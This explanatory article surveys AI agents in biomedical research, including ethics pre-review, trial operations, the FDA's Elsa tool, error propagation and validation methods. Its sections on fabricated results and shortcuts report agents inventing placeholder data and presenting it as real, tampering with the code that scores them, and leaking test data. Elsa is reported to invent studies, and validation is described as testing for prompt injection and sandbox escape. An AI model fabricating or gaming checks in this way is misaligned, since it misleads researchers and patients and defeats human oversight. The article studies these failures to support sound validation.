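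A completeness check can also pass a form that the committee should reject. A consent form might include every required heading and list headaches and dizziness under risks, but omit the most important risk, the danger of stopping one's usual blood-pressure medicine. An agent that finds nothing wrong should therefore report that the checklist is complete, not that the study raises no ethical concerns.

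Researchers have begun to test AI models on the reading step of ethics review. *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review* (Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) is a pilot study of whether GPT-4 and GPT-4o can accurately and consistently extract a study's objectives, design, risks and benefits from research protocols and consent forms in Japanese. Consistency matters because reviewers can't rely on a check that gives different answers for the same document. The pilot did not test whether the models could judge if a study is ethical.

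Fukataki and colleagues rule out using their tool to draft documents. Other researchers are working on drafting. For example, *Transforming Informed Consent Generation Using Large Language Models* (Shi, Luzuriaga and colleagues, 2025) evaluated whether a model could write more readable consent forms. An office would do well to keep drafting and checking separate, since a model that checks its own draft may overlook the same risk twice.

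*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) collects studies in which AI speeds up initial screening by finding incomplete documents or breaches of good clinical practice. According to these studies, people must oversee the work when it involves assessing risk or complex ethical issues. In one study, patients understood more with an AI-based consent approach than in conversations led by physicians, and were equally satisfied. So researchers can measure whether people understand a consent process by asking them, which is better evidence than a readability score.

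Consent checks continue after a trial ends, when a company wants to reuse the data for another purpose. *Large Language Model–Assisted Review of Clinical Trial Informed Consent for Data Reuse* (Amugongo, Schaller and colleagues, 2026) addresses this task with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first finds the relevant passages and then gives them to the model. If the search misses a sentence that restricts reuse, the model will answer from the remaining passages, and its answer may well sound confident. Several of the researchers work for the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim, which has a practical interest in reusing trial data.

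To decide whether its staff can stop checking applications, a research office needs to know how many defective applications the agent finds and how many sound ones it wrongly flags. An overall accuracy score can hide both. If 40 of 400 applications lacked a required statement, a tool that passed every application would be right 90% of the time but miss all 40. The office could measure both by running the agent on old applications whose defects the committee has already recorded.

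### Running clinical trials

*VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe et al., 2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, describes how several agents could work together to choose trial sites. One component reads the protocol and derives the criteria for a suitable hospital or clinic. Others retrieve data about the available sites, rank them and compare combinations of countries. People make the final choice. Once the trial is running, a similar system can forecast recruitment and, if recruitment falls behind, look for the reasons and propose a remedy, such as opening more sites.

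Both systems can produce output that looks sensible but is wrong. A site-selection agent may read the protocol correctly and find accurate recruitment figures, but omit that a hospital no longer has the staff to run another trial. A recruitment agent may correctly detect a shortfall but attribute it to the sites when the real cause is overly strict eligibility criteria. The company could then spend months opening new sites that run into the same problem.

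Burugupalli and colleagues rate site selection as having no plausible impact on patients if it only informs an internal decision. This seems to understate the impact, because the choice of hospitals largely determines which patients can take part. Burugupalli and colleagues' own validation plan includes checking that the system represents different places and populations.

Monitoring follow-ups and data queries are easier to delegate. A data query asks a trial site about a missing or inconsistent entry, such as a visit dated before the patient enrolled. An agent could send reminders by itself, because an unnecessary reminder does little harm. Burugupalli and colleagues also describe a more ambitious version, in which the agent retrieves open findings from monitoring visits, drafts responses, sends them for review and tracks them until they are closed. Review is very important here because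 the same list may include a missing signature and an unreported side effect, and closing the side-effect finding by mistake could hide a safety problem.

There is little evidence yet of how well agents do these tasks. Burugupalli and colleagues, who surveyed 113 sources and interviewed 18 experts, describe the evidence on agents in clinical development as limited, with much of it coming from early implementations. They apply their framework to four trial-related workflows to show how to assess them, but they don't measure how often the agents are right. Most of the team works for AstraZeneca, the chipmaker NVIDIA or IQVIA, which runs trials for drug developers. Their caution is more credible because all three companies could profit from wider use of agents. BioSpace's *As FDA Deploys Agentic AI, Pharma Begins Testing the Next Frontier* similarly describes early industry pilots in medical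 writing, patient engagement and regulatory work.

Matching patients to trials has been measured better. TrialGPT, which researchers led by the US National Institutes of Health described in 2024, judges a patient summary against each of a trial's eligibility criteria. Experts checked 1,015 of these judgements and found 87.3% correct, close to human performance. In a small user study, TrialGPT also cut screening time by 42.6%. These results come from the system's own developers, and the patients were synthetic. Real medical records are longer and messier, though models newer than the GPT-4 used in the study would probably do better.

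TrialGPT's score of 87.3% is per criterion, so its errors add up when a trial has many criteria. If there were 20 and the errors were independent, it would get every criterion right for only about 7% of patients. This figure overstates the problem, since many errors don't change whether a patient qualifies, and human screeners' errors also add up. Even so, the accumulated errors are a good reason to use such a system to find candidates for a person to check, and to have someone check a sample of the patients it rejects.

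Writing eligibility criteria may be harder for a model than applying them. Burugupalli and colleagues cite an evaluation of trial designs written by language models, in which agreement was substantially lower for eligibility criteria and outcome measures than for recruitment and intervention planning. An error in a criterion affects everyone the trial screens.

### The FDA's own use of agents

The FDA has gone further than most organisations in making AI available to its staff. In mid-2025 it introduced Elsa, a language-model tool for tasks such as summarising documents. According to an assessment by HHS, the FDA's parent department, Elsa doesn't determine final outcomes and authorised staff make all decisions.

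Within weeks, employees were reporting errors. CNN interviewed six current and former employees. Three found Elsa helpful for work such as meeting notes and summaries, according to Gizmodo, but three said it invented studies. Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* quotes one employee as saying that "anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable". Another told CNN that the extra vigilance wasted a lot of time, according to Futurism. Many outlets repeated the story, but it relies on the same six people, so it shows that the errors happened but not how often. The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system that staff say frequently invents* reports that Jeremy Walsh, then the FDA's head of AI, acknowledged the problem.

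Elsa's accuracy probably depended on how staff used it. One user told RAPS (2025), a publication for regulatory professionals, that they had probably seen fewer inaccuracies because they uploaded their own documents and asked about those. The tool's built-in knowledge ended in April 2024. Employees told CNN that Elsa lacked access to relevant documents and couldn't answer basic questions, such as how many times a company had applied for approval. Summarising a document that the reviewer has open is much safer than recalling studies, because the reviewer can check the summary against the document.

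The FDA made agents available to all employees on 1 December 2025. Its announcement lists meeting management, reviews of products before they reach the market, safety surveillance afterwards, inspections and administrative work. Use is voluntary. The agency reports that more than 70% of staff had used Elsa. Like Biomni's user numbers, this figure indicates demand, not accuracy. *FDA in Flux* (2025), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, called the quality controls murky at the time.

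A later version, Elsa 4.0, lets staff build their own agents. The FDA has also merged more than 40 sources of applications and other data into one platform and begun connecting it to Elsa, so that staff no longer have to upload each document. This should help staff answer questions such as how often a company has applied. It also gives agents access to far more confidential material and means that a reviewer may not have read the documents behind an answer.

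The agency says experts verify all of Elsa's inputs, analyses and outputs. If they do, the time saved may be modest, as in the university offices. There will also be pressure to check less. Walsh told RAPS in 2025 that the aim was to move towards receiving, reviewing and approving applications in real time, which is hard to reconcile with double-checking a tool's output.

Neither of the FDA's announcements about agents and Elsa 4.0 gives an error rate. It has also been unclear who runs the programme. Walsh and Marty Makary, the commissioner who championed it, had both left by July 2026, when *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported doubts about its governance. In September the agency created the post of deputy commissioner for technology and AI, according to BioSpace's *Mikhail, Davis embody the FDA’s stabilization, Seehafer signals AI revolution is coming*.

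National Law Review's *FDA Publishes Update on Use of “Super Intelligence” in Human Foods Program* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the FDA described AI's role in reviews, inspections and investigations as "assistive" and announced two councils to oversee its use. The councils could start by publishing how often reviewers find errors in the agents' work on each task. A single average would combine errors in meeting notes with errors in safety reviews, where an invented study could affect a drug's approval.

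## How do errors arise and spread in an agent's work?

An agent may invent a study, look up the wrong compound, choose an unsuitable statistical test, lose part of a dataset, or keep a conclusion that its own experiments contradict. Human researchers make most of these errors too, but the errors are more dangerous in an agent's work because each step builds on earlier ones, and people may see only the final report, where the error often doesn't show. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

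| Error | Biomedical example | What the final report shows |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact or citation | The agent supports a dose with a paper that doesn't exist | A normal-looking reference |
| Wrong identifier | It looks up a drug under a related compound's database number | The right drug name with another compound's data |
| Unsuitable test | It treats thousands of cells from six patients as independent observations | A very small p-value |
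| Dropped data | It merges two files and loses every patient whose ID begins with a zero | A smaller sample, if the report gives the sample size |
| Ignored evidence | Switching off a gene has no effect, but the agent still names it as the cause | A confident conclusion |
| Fabricated result | A file fails to load and the agent makes up placeholder values | Complete tables and figures |
| Shortcut | Asked for an accurate diagnostic model, it trains the model on the test patients | An excellent score |

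### Wrong identifiers and unsuitable tests

Databases give each gene, compound and protein structure its own identifier. An agent that gets one wrong may retrieve real data about something else. To test how often a model makes this mistake when working from memory, Ma, Song and colleagues (2026), in *PRAXIS*, had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 write 80 structured records about biological research without tools, then checked the identifiers against public databases. They found errors in 13 of the 30 drug records and 3 of the 10 records on cryo-electron microscopy, a way of imaging protein structures. They found none in the 30 records on proteins, gene editing and large-scale molecular data.

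Most of the drug errors were near misses. Six records had the wrong database entry or a slightly different form of the compound, and four had the wrong stereochemistry, the arrangement of a molecule's atoms in space. *Crucible* (2026), which tests agents on chemistry research, likewise found that the most common error in the analysis stage across 14 models was giving the right molecular formula but the wrong isomer, a molecule with the same atoms arranged differently. Similar molecules can behave very differently in the body, so a near miss can be as harmful as an obvious error, and it is harder to spot.

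Looking up the identifiers fixes most of these errors. When Ma and colleagues' software searched for the drugs by name, it replaced all 13 faulty entries, and a spot check found 12 of the replacements acceptable. But agents still have to give their tools the right input. *DrugCoding* (2026) reports that agents sometimes chose the right sequence of tools but passed them the wrong molecular strings, the text codes that describe a molecule's structure. In *MolDesignBench* (2026), one model tried to remove a chemical group that the molecule didn't contain.

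An agent can also run an unsuitable statistical test without getting an error message. Ma and colleagues give the example of a Wilcoxon test on single cells, which ranks the cells from two groups and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. Suppose a study has three treated and three untreated patients, with 10,000 cells from each. If the agent applies the test to the six patients' averages, the smallest two-sided p-value it can get is 0.1, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. If it applies the test to all 60,000 cells, it can get a p-value below one in a million just because one patient had unusual cells.

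### Why a chain of steps is worse than a single answer

An agent passes most of its answers straight to the next step, whereas someone who asks a model a single question can look at the answer before using it. Suppose an agent looking for new uses of existing drugs retrieves the mirror image of the compound it wanted. It downloads that structure, simulates how well the molecule binds to the target protein, ranks it above the alternatives and recommends that the laboratory buy the drug. Every step after the retrieval works correctly, but on the wrong molecule. Ma and colleagues estimate that, without a check on identifiers, a third of their 30 drug records would have carried a wrong or doubtful molecule into later work.

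Ordinary software often stops when something goes wrong. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can instead fail silently, so that the effects of a bad early decision appear only many steps later. The mirror-image compound, for example, produces no error message because its identifier is valid.

Even a low error rate per step can make a long run likely to fail. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and the steps are independent, all *n* steps succeed with probability *pⁿ*. At 98% reliability per step, all 50 steps of a run succeed only about 36% of the time. Biomni's tasks averaged 6 to 24 steps, depending on the type of task. At the same reliability, the success rate would be about 89% for 6 steps and 62% for 24.

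Repairing errors along the way makes a workflow much more likely to succeed. If each of 50 steps has a 2% chance of error, and the agent or a person repairs 80% of errors before they affect later steps, 0.4% of steps remain wrong and all 50 succeed about 82% of the time. Without any checking, each step would have to be about 99.9% reliable for the workflow to succeed 95% of the time.

These figures assume that steps fail independently and at a constant rate, and that a single error ruins the run. They are too pessimistic if errors cluster. For example, an agent might misread the dataset in 2% of runs, get every step wrong in those runs, and make no mistakes in the rest. Each step would still be 98% reliable on average, but 98% of runs would be flawless rather than 36%. Many errors are also harmless or easy to recover from, such as a crash that prompts the agent to rewrite its code.

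The figures are too optimistic if steps become less reliable as the run goes on, for instance because the agent's summary of its earlier work has lost a caveat. They can also overstate the value of checking. Two independent checks that each catch 80% of errors would raise the success rate over 50 steps to about 96%, but if the second checker is a copy of the first and misses the same errors, the rate stays at 82%. An early error can also make later errors more likely, which adds errors to flawed runs but doesn't change the chance of a flawless one.

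### When agents ignore their own results

An experiment can reveal an earlier mistake, but only if the agent uses the result. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agents do this, using more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific domains, mostly in chemistry and materials science. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or the open model GPT-OSS-120B, each in two simple setups.

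One task was to identify the positively charged ions in a simulated solution. The agent could add reagents, measure acidity, heat the sample, and look for colours or solids forming. The sample was limited, so the agent had to choose tests that would tell the candidates apart. The easiest version had three to five common ions as candidates, and the hardest had at least 15, some of which react in similar ways.

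Ríos-García and colleagues then labelled the steps in a sample of runs as hypotheses, tests, evidence, changes of belief and so on. The sample contained 619 runs, according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, and showed the following:

- in 68% of runs, the agent obtained a result and carried on without using it;
- in 53%, it stated a hypothesis without designing an experiment to test it;
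- in 71%, it never updated a belief;
- in 26%, it revised a belief because the evidence contradicted it;
- in 7%, it used several independent tests of the same hypothesis.

The 68% figure counts every run with at least one ignored result, so it makes the problem look worse than it is. The rate was highest, at 82%, in tasks that mainly require following a procedure, where agents also performed best. Ignoring a routine intermediate result in those tasks may do no harm. In tasks that depend on testing hypotheses, the rate was lower, at 60%, but performance was much worse. On the hardest versions of the ion task and a similar task about molecular structures, even the best agent scored below 60%, and the chance of getting all six attempts right was under 5% on both.

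These results fit the advice of N. M. Anoop Krishnan, one of the study's senior researchers, who told Science News that AI is best suited to well-defined tasks "where we know exactly what we want".

Ríos-García and colleagues argue that better software around the model won't solve the problem. In their analysis, the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, while the surrounding software accounted for 1.5%. Giving agents the first steps of earlier successful runs helped with procedural tasks, but on the harder tasks agents improved only when they received almost the entire solution.

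However, that comparison covered only two basic setups, and a better one might help. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a system that makes an agent record its hypotheses, tests and beliefs explicitly. In three tasks, the agent changed its beliefs in both directions as evidence came in. This shows that agents can revise their beliefs if the software requires it, but not that the revised beliefs are more accurate.

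The models that Ríos-García and colleagues tested are also fairly old. GPT-4o, for example, dates from 2024. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1. The study used simulated organisms with 20 invented genes and one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. An agent could raise, lower or block gene activity and observe three traits. It then had to name the fault and propose how to restore the traits to normal.

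Opus 4.6 restored all 20 organisms of medium difficulty but correctly diagnosed only 55% of them. An agent can restore an organism without diagnosing it correctly because changing a different gene can compensate for the fault.

The agents usually had the evidence they needed. Gogleva and colleagues looked at organisms whose initial symptoms also fit a wrong diagnosis that an experiment could rule out. In 91% of these sessions, the agent ran at least one such experiment before giving its diagnosis, but only 30% of those sessions ended with the right one. One agent ran three experiments that all counted against a gene called G008, ran 14 more, and then blamed G008. Its proposed treatment worked, so someone who looked only at the outcome would have no reason to doubt the diagnosis.

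Running more experiments did not help much. Agents diagnosed 71% of cases correctly when they had tried both raising and lowering the activity of the faulty component, compared with 4% when they had tried only one of these. The difference may be partly because agents that already suspected the right component tested it more thoroughly.

Gogleva and colleagues also tested which part of the reasoning failed. They gave each model a complete record of experiments, two possible faults and the results expected under each fault. The models then chose the right fault 88% to 100% of the time. When they had to work out the expected results themselves, accuracy fell to between 51% and 74%. If an agent wrote down what it expected under each explanation before running an experiment, a biologist could see where a prediction was wrong, though this would not remove the weakness.

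Drug-design agents also fail to learn from their results. In *SMDD-Bench* (2026), they repeatedly tested variants of structures that had already failed, without working out which feature had caused the failure.

In the simulated organisms, invented gene names prevented the agents from using what they had learned about biology in training. With real genes, that knowledge can override the data. Zhang and Li (2026) tested this in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* by removing or reversing the evidence in single-cell datasets. In one run, they deleted the gene PECAM1 from the data and asked the agent which gene identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels. The agent noted that PECAM1 was missing but still gave it as the answer, which is correct but couldn't have come from the data.

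Across 18 questions, agents built on Claude models, including the recent Opus 5.5, were right 95% of the time when given the data and 83% without it. When Zhang and Li altered the data to support a different answer, the agents gave that answer in only 61% of runs. On the ten questions about genes, replacing the gene names with codes raised this rate from 58% to 93%. The agents could evidently analyse the data but often relied on what they already knew.

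In most of the runs that kept the old answer, the agent never mentioned a conflict with the data. A scientist might reasonably distrust data that contradict well-established biology, but a researcher looking for something new needs to know when they do.

### Fabricated results and shortcuts

Fabrication can begin with an ordinary technical failure. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) describes a pattern in the logs of research agents in which an analysis fails to run, and the agent generates placeholder data and reports the results as if the analysis had worked. Programmers often use placeholder data to test code, which is harmless as long as they replace it before drawing conclusions.

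*Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) reports results from a benchmark that puts agents in 33 scenarios where completing the task would require misconduct. Removing explicit pressure to finish the task made undisclosed fabrication less common, but the agents still generated synthetic data. Telling an agent that it may report failure is therefore a sensible precaution, but a laboratory shouldn't rely on it. The paper also cites another benchmark, SciIntBench, in which models were more likely to help with misconduct when the request was less explicit.

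Some of the highest measured error rates come from machine-learning research. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalidated results in about 80% of the cases inspected. It also cites a 2026 study that recorded 114 integrity failures, most of which were claims about work the agents had never done or numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence. The 80% figure combines invented results with results that were invalid for other reasons, and it comes from older agents in a different field, so it can't be used to estimate how often a current biomedical agent will invent data.

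A single fact can determine whether dropping data is misconduct. *Diagnostic Foundation for Evaluating LLMs' Research Integrity as Co-Scientists* (2026) pairs 18 tasks that invite misconduct with legitimate versions. In one medical task, the user says that three samples were "almost certainly contaminated". Excluding them could be a way to remove inconvenient results. In the legitimate version, excluding them would be normal quality control, because the user has confirmed the contamination and the laboratory notebook recorded it at the time. An agent therefore needs access to the notebook, or to someone who knows what happened.

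An agent takes a shortcut when it meets the stated goal without doing the intended work, as the agent did that ran out of time and returned the first gene on its list. *Beyond fabrication* also cites evidence that agents tamper with the code that scores them, or leak data reserved for the final test, when they have the opportunity.

Another shortcut is to try many analyses and report only the best one. If a drug has no effect and an agent runs 20 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. People do this too, but an agent can run the 20 tests in minutes. To detect this shortcut, a reviewer needs the trajectory, which developers often don't publish. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems, mostly for computational research. It found that developers had released code for 83% of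 the systems, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

### Human analysts err and disagree too

Human research also contains many errors. *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta, 2016) found that Excel had corrupted some gene names in about a fifth of genomics papers that came with Excel gene lists, for example by turning SEPT2 into a date. Both the researchers and the journals missed these errors.

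Competent analysts can also reach different conclusions from the same data. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister et al., 2020), 70 teams tested the same nine hypotheses on the same brain scans. No two teams chose the same workflow. On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority about a hypothesis, when the maximum possible was 50%. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann et al., 2018), 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty found a statistically significant effect and nine did not.

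Much of the disagreement between these teams came from defensible choices, such as how to process the scans or which other variables to take into account. It would therefore be unfair to reject an agent's analysis just because an expert would have done it differently. Inventing data or ignoring a result, however, is a clear error. A fair comparison would give people and agents the same task and count clear errors separately from differences in judgement.

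Disagreement between human teams also shows how uncertain a conclusion is, but repeated runs of one agent may not reveal that uncertainty. Zhang and Li's Claude agents gave the same answer 98% of the time when rerun on the same data, but only 41% of their runs were both correct and responsive when the evidence was removed or reversed. A laboratory could get some of the benefit of having many teams by using agents to repeat an analysis cheaply with different reasonable methods. But it would have to specify those methods or use different models, because rerunning the same agent would mostly reproduce its first answer.

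## How can an agent be validated?

Validating an agent means showing with evidence that it performs acceptably in its context of use. The context of use is a written statement of what the agent is for, who uses it, what data it may read and which decisions its output affects. An agent that is valid for listing candidate genes may not be valid for choosing the dose in a trial, even if the software is identical. A high score on a public benchmark is not sufficient evidence, so a laboratory also has to run its own tests on the kind of data it works with.

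### Why ordinary software tests fall short

To test ordinary software, a tester chooses an input, works out the correct output and checks that the program produces it. A program that passes once will normally pass again. An agent given the same request twice may use different tools, write different code and word its report differently, and both runs may be sound. Requiring identical output will therefore reject good runs, and one good run is weak evidence that the next will be good.

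Burugupalli and colleagues, who developed the VITAL framework for validating agents in drug development, recommend judging whether the important results are stable across runs. The conclusion should stay the same, the numbers should agree within a tolerance set in advance, and the agent should stay within its permissions, but the wording and the order of the steps may vary. Testers can't try every path, because an analysis with ten steps and three reasonable choices at each has 59,049 of them. They have to choose representative cases, borderline cases, foreseeable misuse and rare failures that would do serious harm.

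A faulty analysis can also produce an answer that looks correct. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI in Bioinformatics*, Ang, Lipovich and colleagues (2026) describe analyses that run without errors but are scientifically invalid. For example, a survival model can run normally even if someone chose the patient subgroups by looking at who survived. They are particularly concerned about agents that repair their own work. Correcting a file path is harmless, but an agent that gets an empty result might lower a quality threshold and try again. If it saves only the last run, nobody will know that the original threshold gave an empty result.

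*Evaluating Agentic Bioinformatics through Function, Evidence, and Validation* (Pham and Hy, 2026) argues that evaluators should judge the whole workflow and not just the final answer. Testers have to check both the workflow and the answer, because an agent can follow a well-documented procedure and still reach a wrong conclusion.

### Five areas of behaviour

VITAL divides an agent's behaviour into five areas to test. One of its examples is an AstraZeneca system that analyses patient data to study how common a disease is and how doctors treat it.

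Tests of reasoning and planning check whether the agent breaks its goal into a complete, sensibly ordered set of steps, and whether it stops or asks for help when it should. For example, a tester could ask the AstraZeneca system to compare two treatments and check that it defines the patient group first.

Testing tool use means checking whether the agent calls the right program with the right settings, and only where it has permission. Burugupalli and colleagues propose testing how the agent handles malformed files and unavailable databases, and whether it can break out of the closed environment where it runs code.

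To validate retrieval, testers check that the agent finds relevant material in approved sources, cites it accurately and handles disagreements between sources. They also check that it resists prompt injection, which is text in a document that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction.

Coordination concerns the information lost when one component hands work to another. For instance, one component might correctly exclude children from the patient group but fail to pass that rule to the component that runs the statistics.

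The last area is human–agent interaction. Burugupalli and colleagues treat human review as a safeguard that needs testing too. A reviewer who sees only the final recommendation can't tell whether the agent skipped an important source, and approval at the start gives little control over what the agent does later. Testers should check that the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent harm, and that people can still stop the agent late in a long run.

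VITAL is a sensible checklist, but there is no evidence yet that it catches more faults than existing methods. Burugupalli and colleagues illustrate it with four workflows. Two are real AstraZeneca systems, which they describe only in outline to protect trade secrets, and the other two are hypothetical. They name faults that a plausible answer could hide, such as a site-ranking agent silently ignoring missing data, but they don't report how often their tests caught such faults. AstraZeneca funded the work, and the team's employers would benefit if the industry accepted this way of approving agents.

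The team plans to evaluate VITAL on three to five systems over 12 to 18 months. The study may measure whether independent validators give a system the same risk rating and what share of known faults they detect. It would take place at AstraZeneca and IQVIA, so a test by an organisation with no stake in the framework would still be valuable.

### A test plan for one agent

Suppose a hospital laboratory wants an agent to compare gene activity in tumours from treated and untreated patients. The agent's context of use might state that it reads files without names or addresses, reports which genes differ, and never excludes a patient from the analysis without approval. The laboratory should set the pass marks before testing, because it will otherwise be tempted to accept whatever the agent achieves.

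The laboratory could start by testing the agent on data with a known answer. For example, it could split real measurements from untreated patients at random into two groups and raise the recorded activity of 50 genes in one group by a known amount. The agent should find most of the 50 and few others. The laboratory could also leave the two groups unchanged, in which case an agent that reports a long list of differences has failed. In some tests, the laboratory should replace the gene names with codes, because the agents in Zhang and Li's experiments often answered from memory.

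The laboratory could then plant errors in protocols or data and check whether the agent finds them. *From Task Executors to Research Partners* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark called BioLP-bench that tests whether models can find critical mistakes inserted into laboratory protocols. In *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), experts changed a detail of a protocol, such as an incubation temperature, so that the experiment would clearly fail, and the model had to work out the error from the result.

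| Planted fault | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| A sample labelled male shows no activity from genes on the Y chromosome | Flag a possible sample mix-up |
| One patient appears twice under different IDs | Notice the near-identical measurements and ask before counting both |
| One hospital supplied all the treated samples and another all the untreated ones | Report that the data can't separate the treatment's effect from the hospital's |
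| A file fails to load | Stop and report it, without filling the gap |

The test should include just as many clean datasets, because an agent that raised an alarm every time would find every fault.

Next, the agent could try to reproduce published analyses. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the raw data, research objective and methods of published studies, then compared their output files with the published ones. It had to specify the methods because a different but valid method can give different numbers. Another language model screened the agents' requests for web pages and refused any that could reveal the results. A mismatch can also come from a mistake in the original paper, so someone should investigate mismatches before counting them as failures. A laboratory's own unpublished analyses make better tests, since the model can't have seen them in training.

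Some questions have no single right answer, such as whether a group of genes suggests a plausible mechanism. At least two experts should grade each answer independently, without knowing whether a person or an agent wrote it, and the laboratory should record how often the experts agree.

A language model can grade agents' work, but experts should check a sample of its grades. In *OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026), Claude Opus 5 classified agents' failures, and its repeated passes agreed with a kappa of 0.76, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The model was fairly consistent, but it could have repeated the same mistakes in each pass.

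The laboratory also needs to know how well its own analysts do on the same tests. If they miss a third of the planted faults, an agent that misses a fifth would be an improvement. The analysts should get the same data and instructions as the agent, and the laboratory should count everyone's hours, including the time people spend checking the agent's work.

### How many runs are enough?

An agent that passes 60 runs in a row could still fail about one time in 20. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of passing all 60 runs is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰, which is about 4.6% when *p* is 5%. Researchers conventionally rule out any failure rate that would produce the observed result less than 5% of the time, so 60 passes rule out only rates above about 4.9%.

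| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If an agent completes a series of runs without a failure, dividing three by the number of runs gives an approximate upper limit on its failure rate, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 runs if none fails, and about 475 if one does. Comparing an agent with human analysts also requires large samples. A laboratory would need about 200 tests of each to reliably distinguish an agent that is right 90% of the time from analysts who are right 80% of the time, though fewer may be enough if both work on the same datasets.

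These figures assume that the runs are independent and resemble the agent's real work. Suppose the agent always fails on one kind of dataset, which makes up 10% of the datasets the laboratory handles. If the laboratory does ten runs on each of six datasets, it has a 53% chance of missing the problem. With one run on each of 60 datasets, the chance is 0.2%. Shaked and Nagisetty found that three runs of the same task usually gave similar scores, and they averaged the three before calculating their margins of error. A laboratory should repeat a few tasks to check whether the results are stable, and use the rest of its runs on different datasets.

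The agents in BixBench3 took an average of 6.8 hours and $43 per task. At that rate, 300 runs would cost about $13,000 and take 2,040 hours of computing, although many could run at once and smaller tasks would cost less. Checking the results could be the greater burden, since half an hour of an expert's time per run would add up to 150 hours. This is a strong reason to use data with known answers, because ordinary software can then mark the results.

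### What the public benchmarks measure

Public benchmarks can help a laboratory decide which agents to test. Agents now do well on many short, well-defined questions but still often fail on longer analyses.

Parts of LAB-Bench, on which Biomni roughly matched human experts, have become too easy. Its successor, LABBench2 (Laurent and colleagues), has more than 1,900 tasks. It replaces multiple-choice questions with open ones and often requires the model to find the relevant paper or file. Accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on LAB-Bench, depending on the model and the type of task. Models were good at reading a figure they were given but much worse at finding the right paper and the right figure in it. Retrieving information from specialised databases remained among the hardest tasks, even with web search and code. The models tested, such as Claude Opus 4.5, are now about a year old.

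The Deep Research agent answered about half of BixBench's open-ended questions correctly. The version that Weidener and colleagues used has 54 scenarios. Koch and colleagues think that current models can carry out many tasks as large as BixBench's in sequence, so their BixBench3 requires the analyses of a whole study. It has 20 tasks with 138 required output files in total. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best: on average, 48% of its files for a task were close enough to the published ones to preserve their main biological meaning. The next three models scored 46% or 47%, but each model did each task only once, so these differences are too small to rank them. On tasks with more than 100 gigabytes of raw data, the models averaged 10%.

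Because the agents received the methods, BixBench3 doesn't test whether they can choose a suitable analysis. All of its authors worked for Edison Scientific, and four also helped develop Robin.

OmicsBench splits 97 study-sized tasks into 662 subtasks and gives them to the agent one at a time in a single session. Claude Opus 5 had the best average score, 0.57 out of 1, which rose to 0.67 when it was told about failed answers and could try again. These scores include partial credit. Excluding subtasks with a fixed set of choices, where agents tended to guess their way through the options, only 15% to 24% of subtasks scored at least 0.7 on the first attempt, depending on the agent, and 22% to 34% did within three attempts. The most common failure was submitting far too many or far too few results. Scores were lower on subtasks that built on earlier answers.

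The software around the model may also affect a score, but the evidence is mixed. *BIABench* (2026), a benchmark for analysing microscope images, reports that on another benchmark, BiomniBench, changing this software affected scores more than moving to a new generation of model did. On OmicsBench, however, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored within 0.02 of their earlier results when they ran in different software. A laboratory should therefore test the exact combination of model and software it plans to use.

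The December 2025 review by Weidener and colleagues found 14 benchmarks for preclinical research, all of which tested isolated components such as data analysis or protocol design. The review gives the example of a researcher who refines a hypothesis on Tuesday, learns of a budget cut on Thursday and writes a proposal the following week. None of the benchmarks would show whether an agent remembered the hypothesis and the budget cut when it helped with the proposal. Weidener and colleagues develop the Deep Research agent, so they have a stake in the subject, and "isolated" is slightly unfair to benchmarks that include repeated rounds of experimental design. The later BixBench3 and OmicsBench test much longer sequences of work, but neither covers a project that people put down and resume over several days.

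### Why experimental confirmation is a bottleneck

Tests on existing data can show that an agent analyses data correctly, but finding out whether its new biological idea is true usually requires an experiment. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026) contrasts this with mathematics and program search, where a computer can often check a proposed solution immediately and at almost no cost. A system in those fields can generate huge numbers of candidates and keep the ones that work. In biology, each test is slow and expensive, and its result is only partly informative.

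Suppose an agent proposes 100 drug targets, of which ten are real. A laboratory tests all of them with an experiment that detects 80% of real targets but also gives a positive result for 10% of false ones. It will get eight true positives and nine false positives, and miss two real targets. More than half of the apparent successes will therefore be wrong. Further experiments can identify these errors, but each takes time and money.

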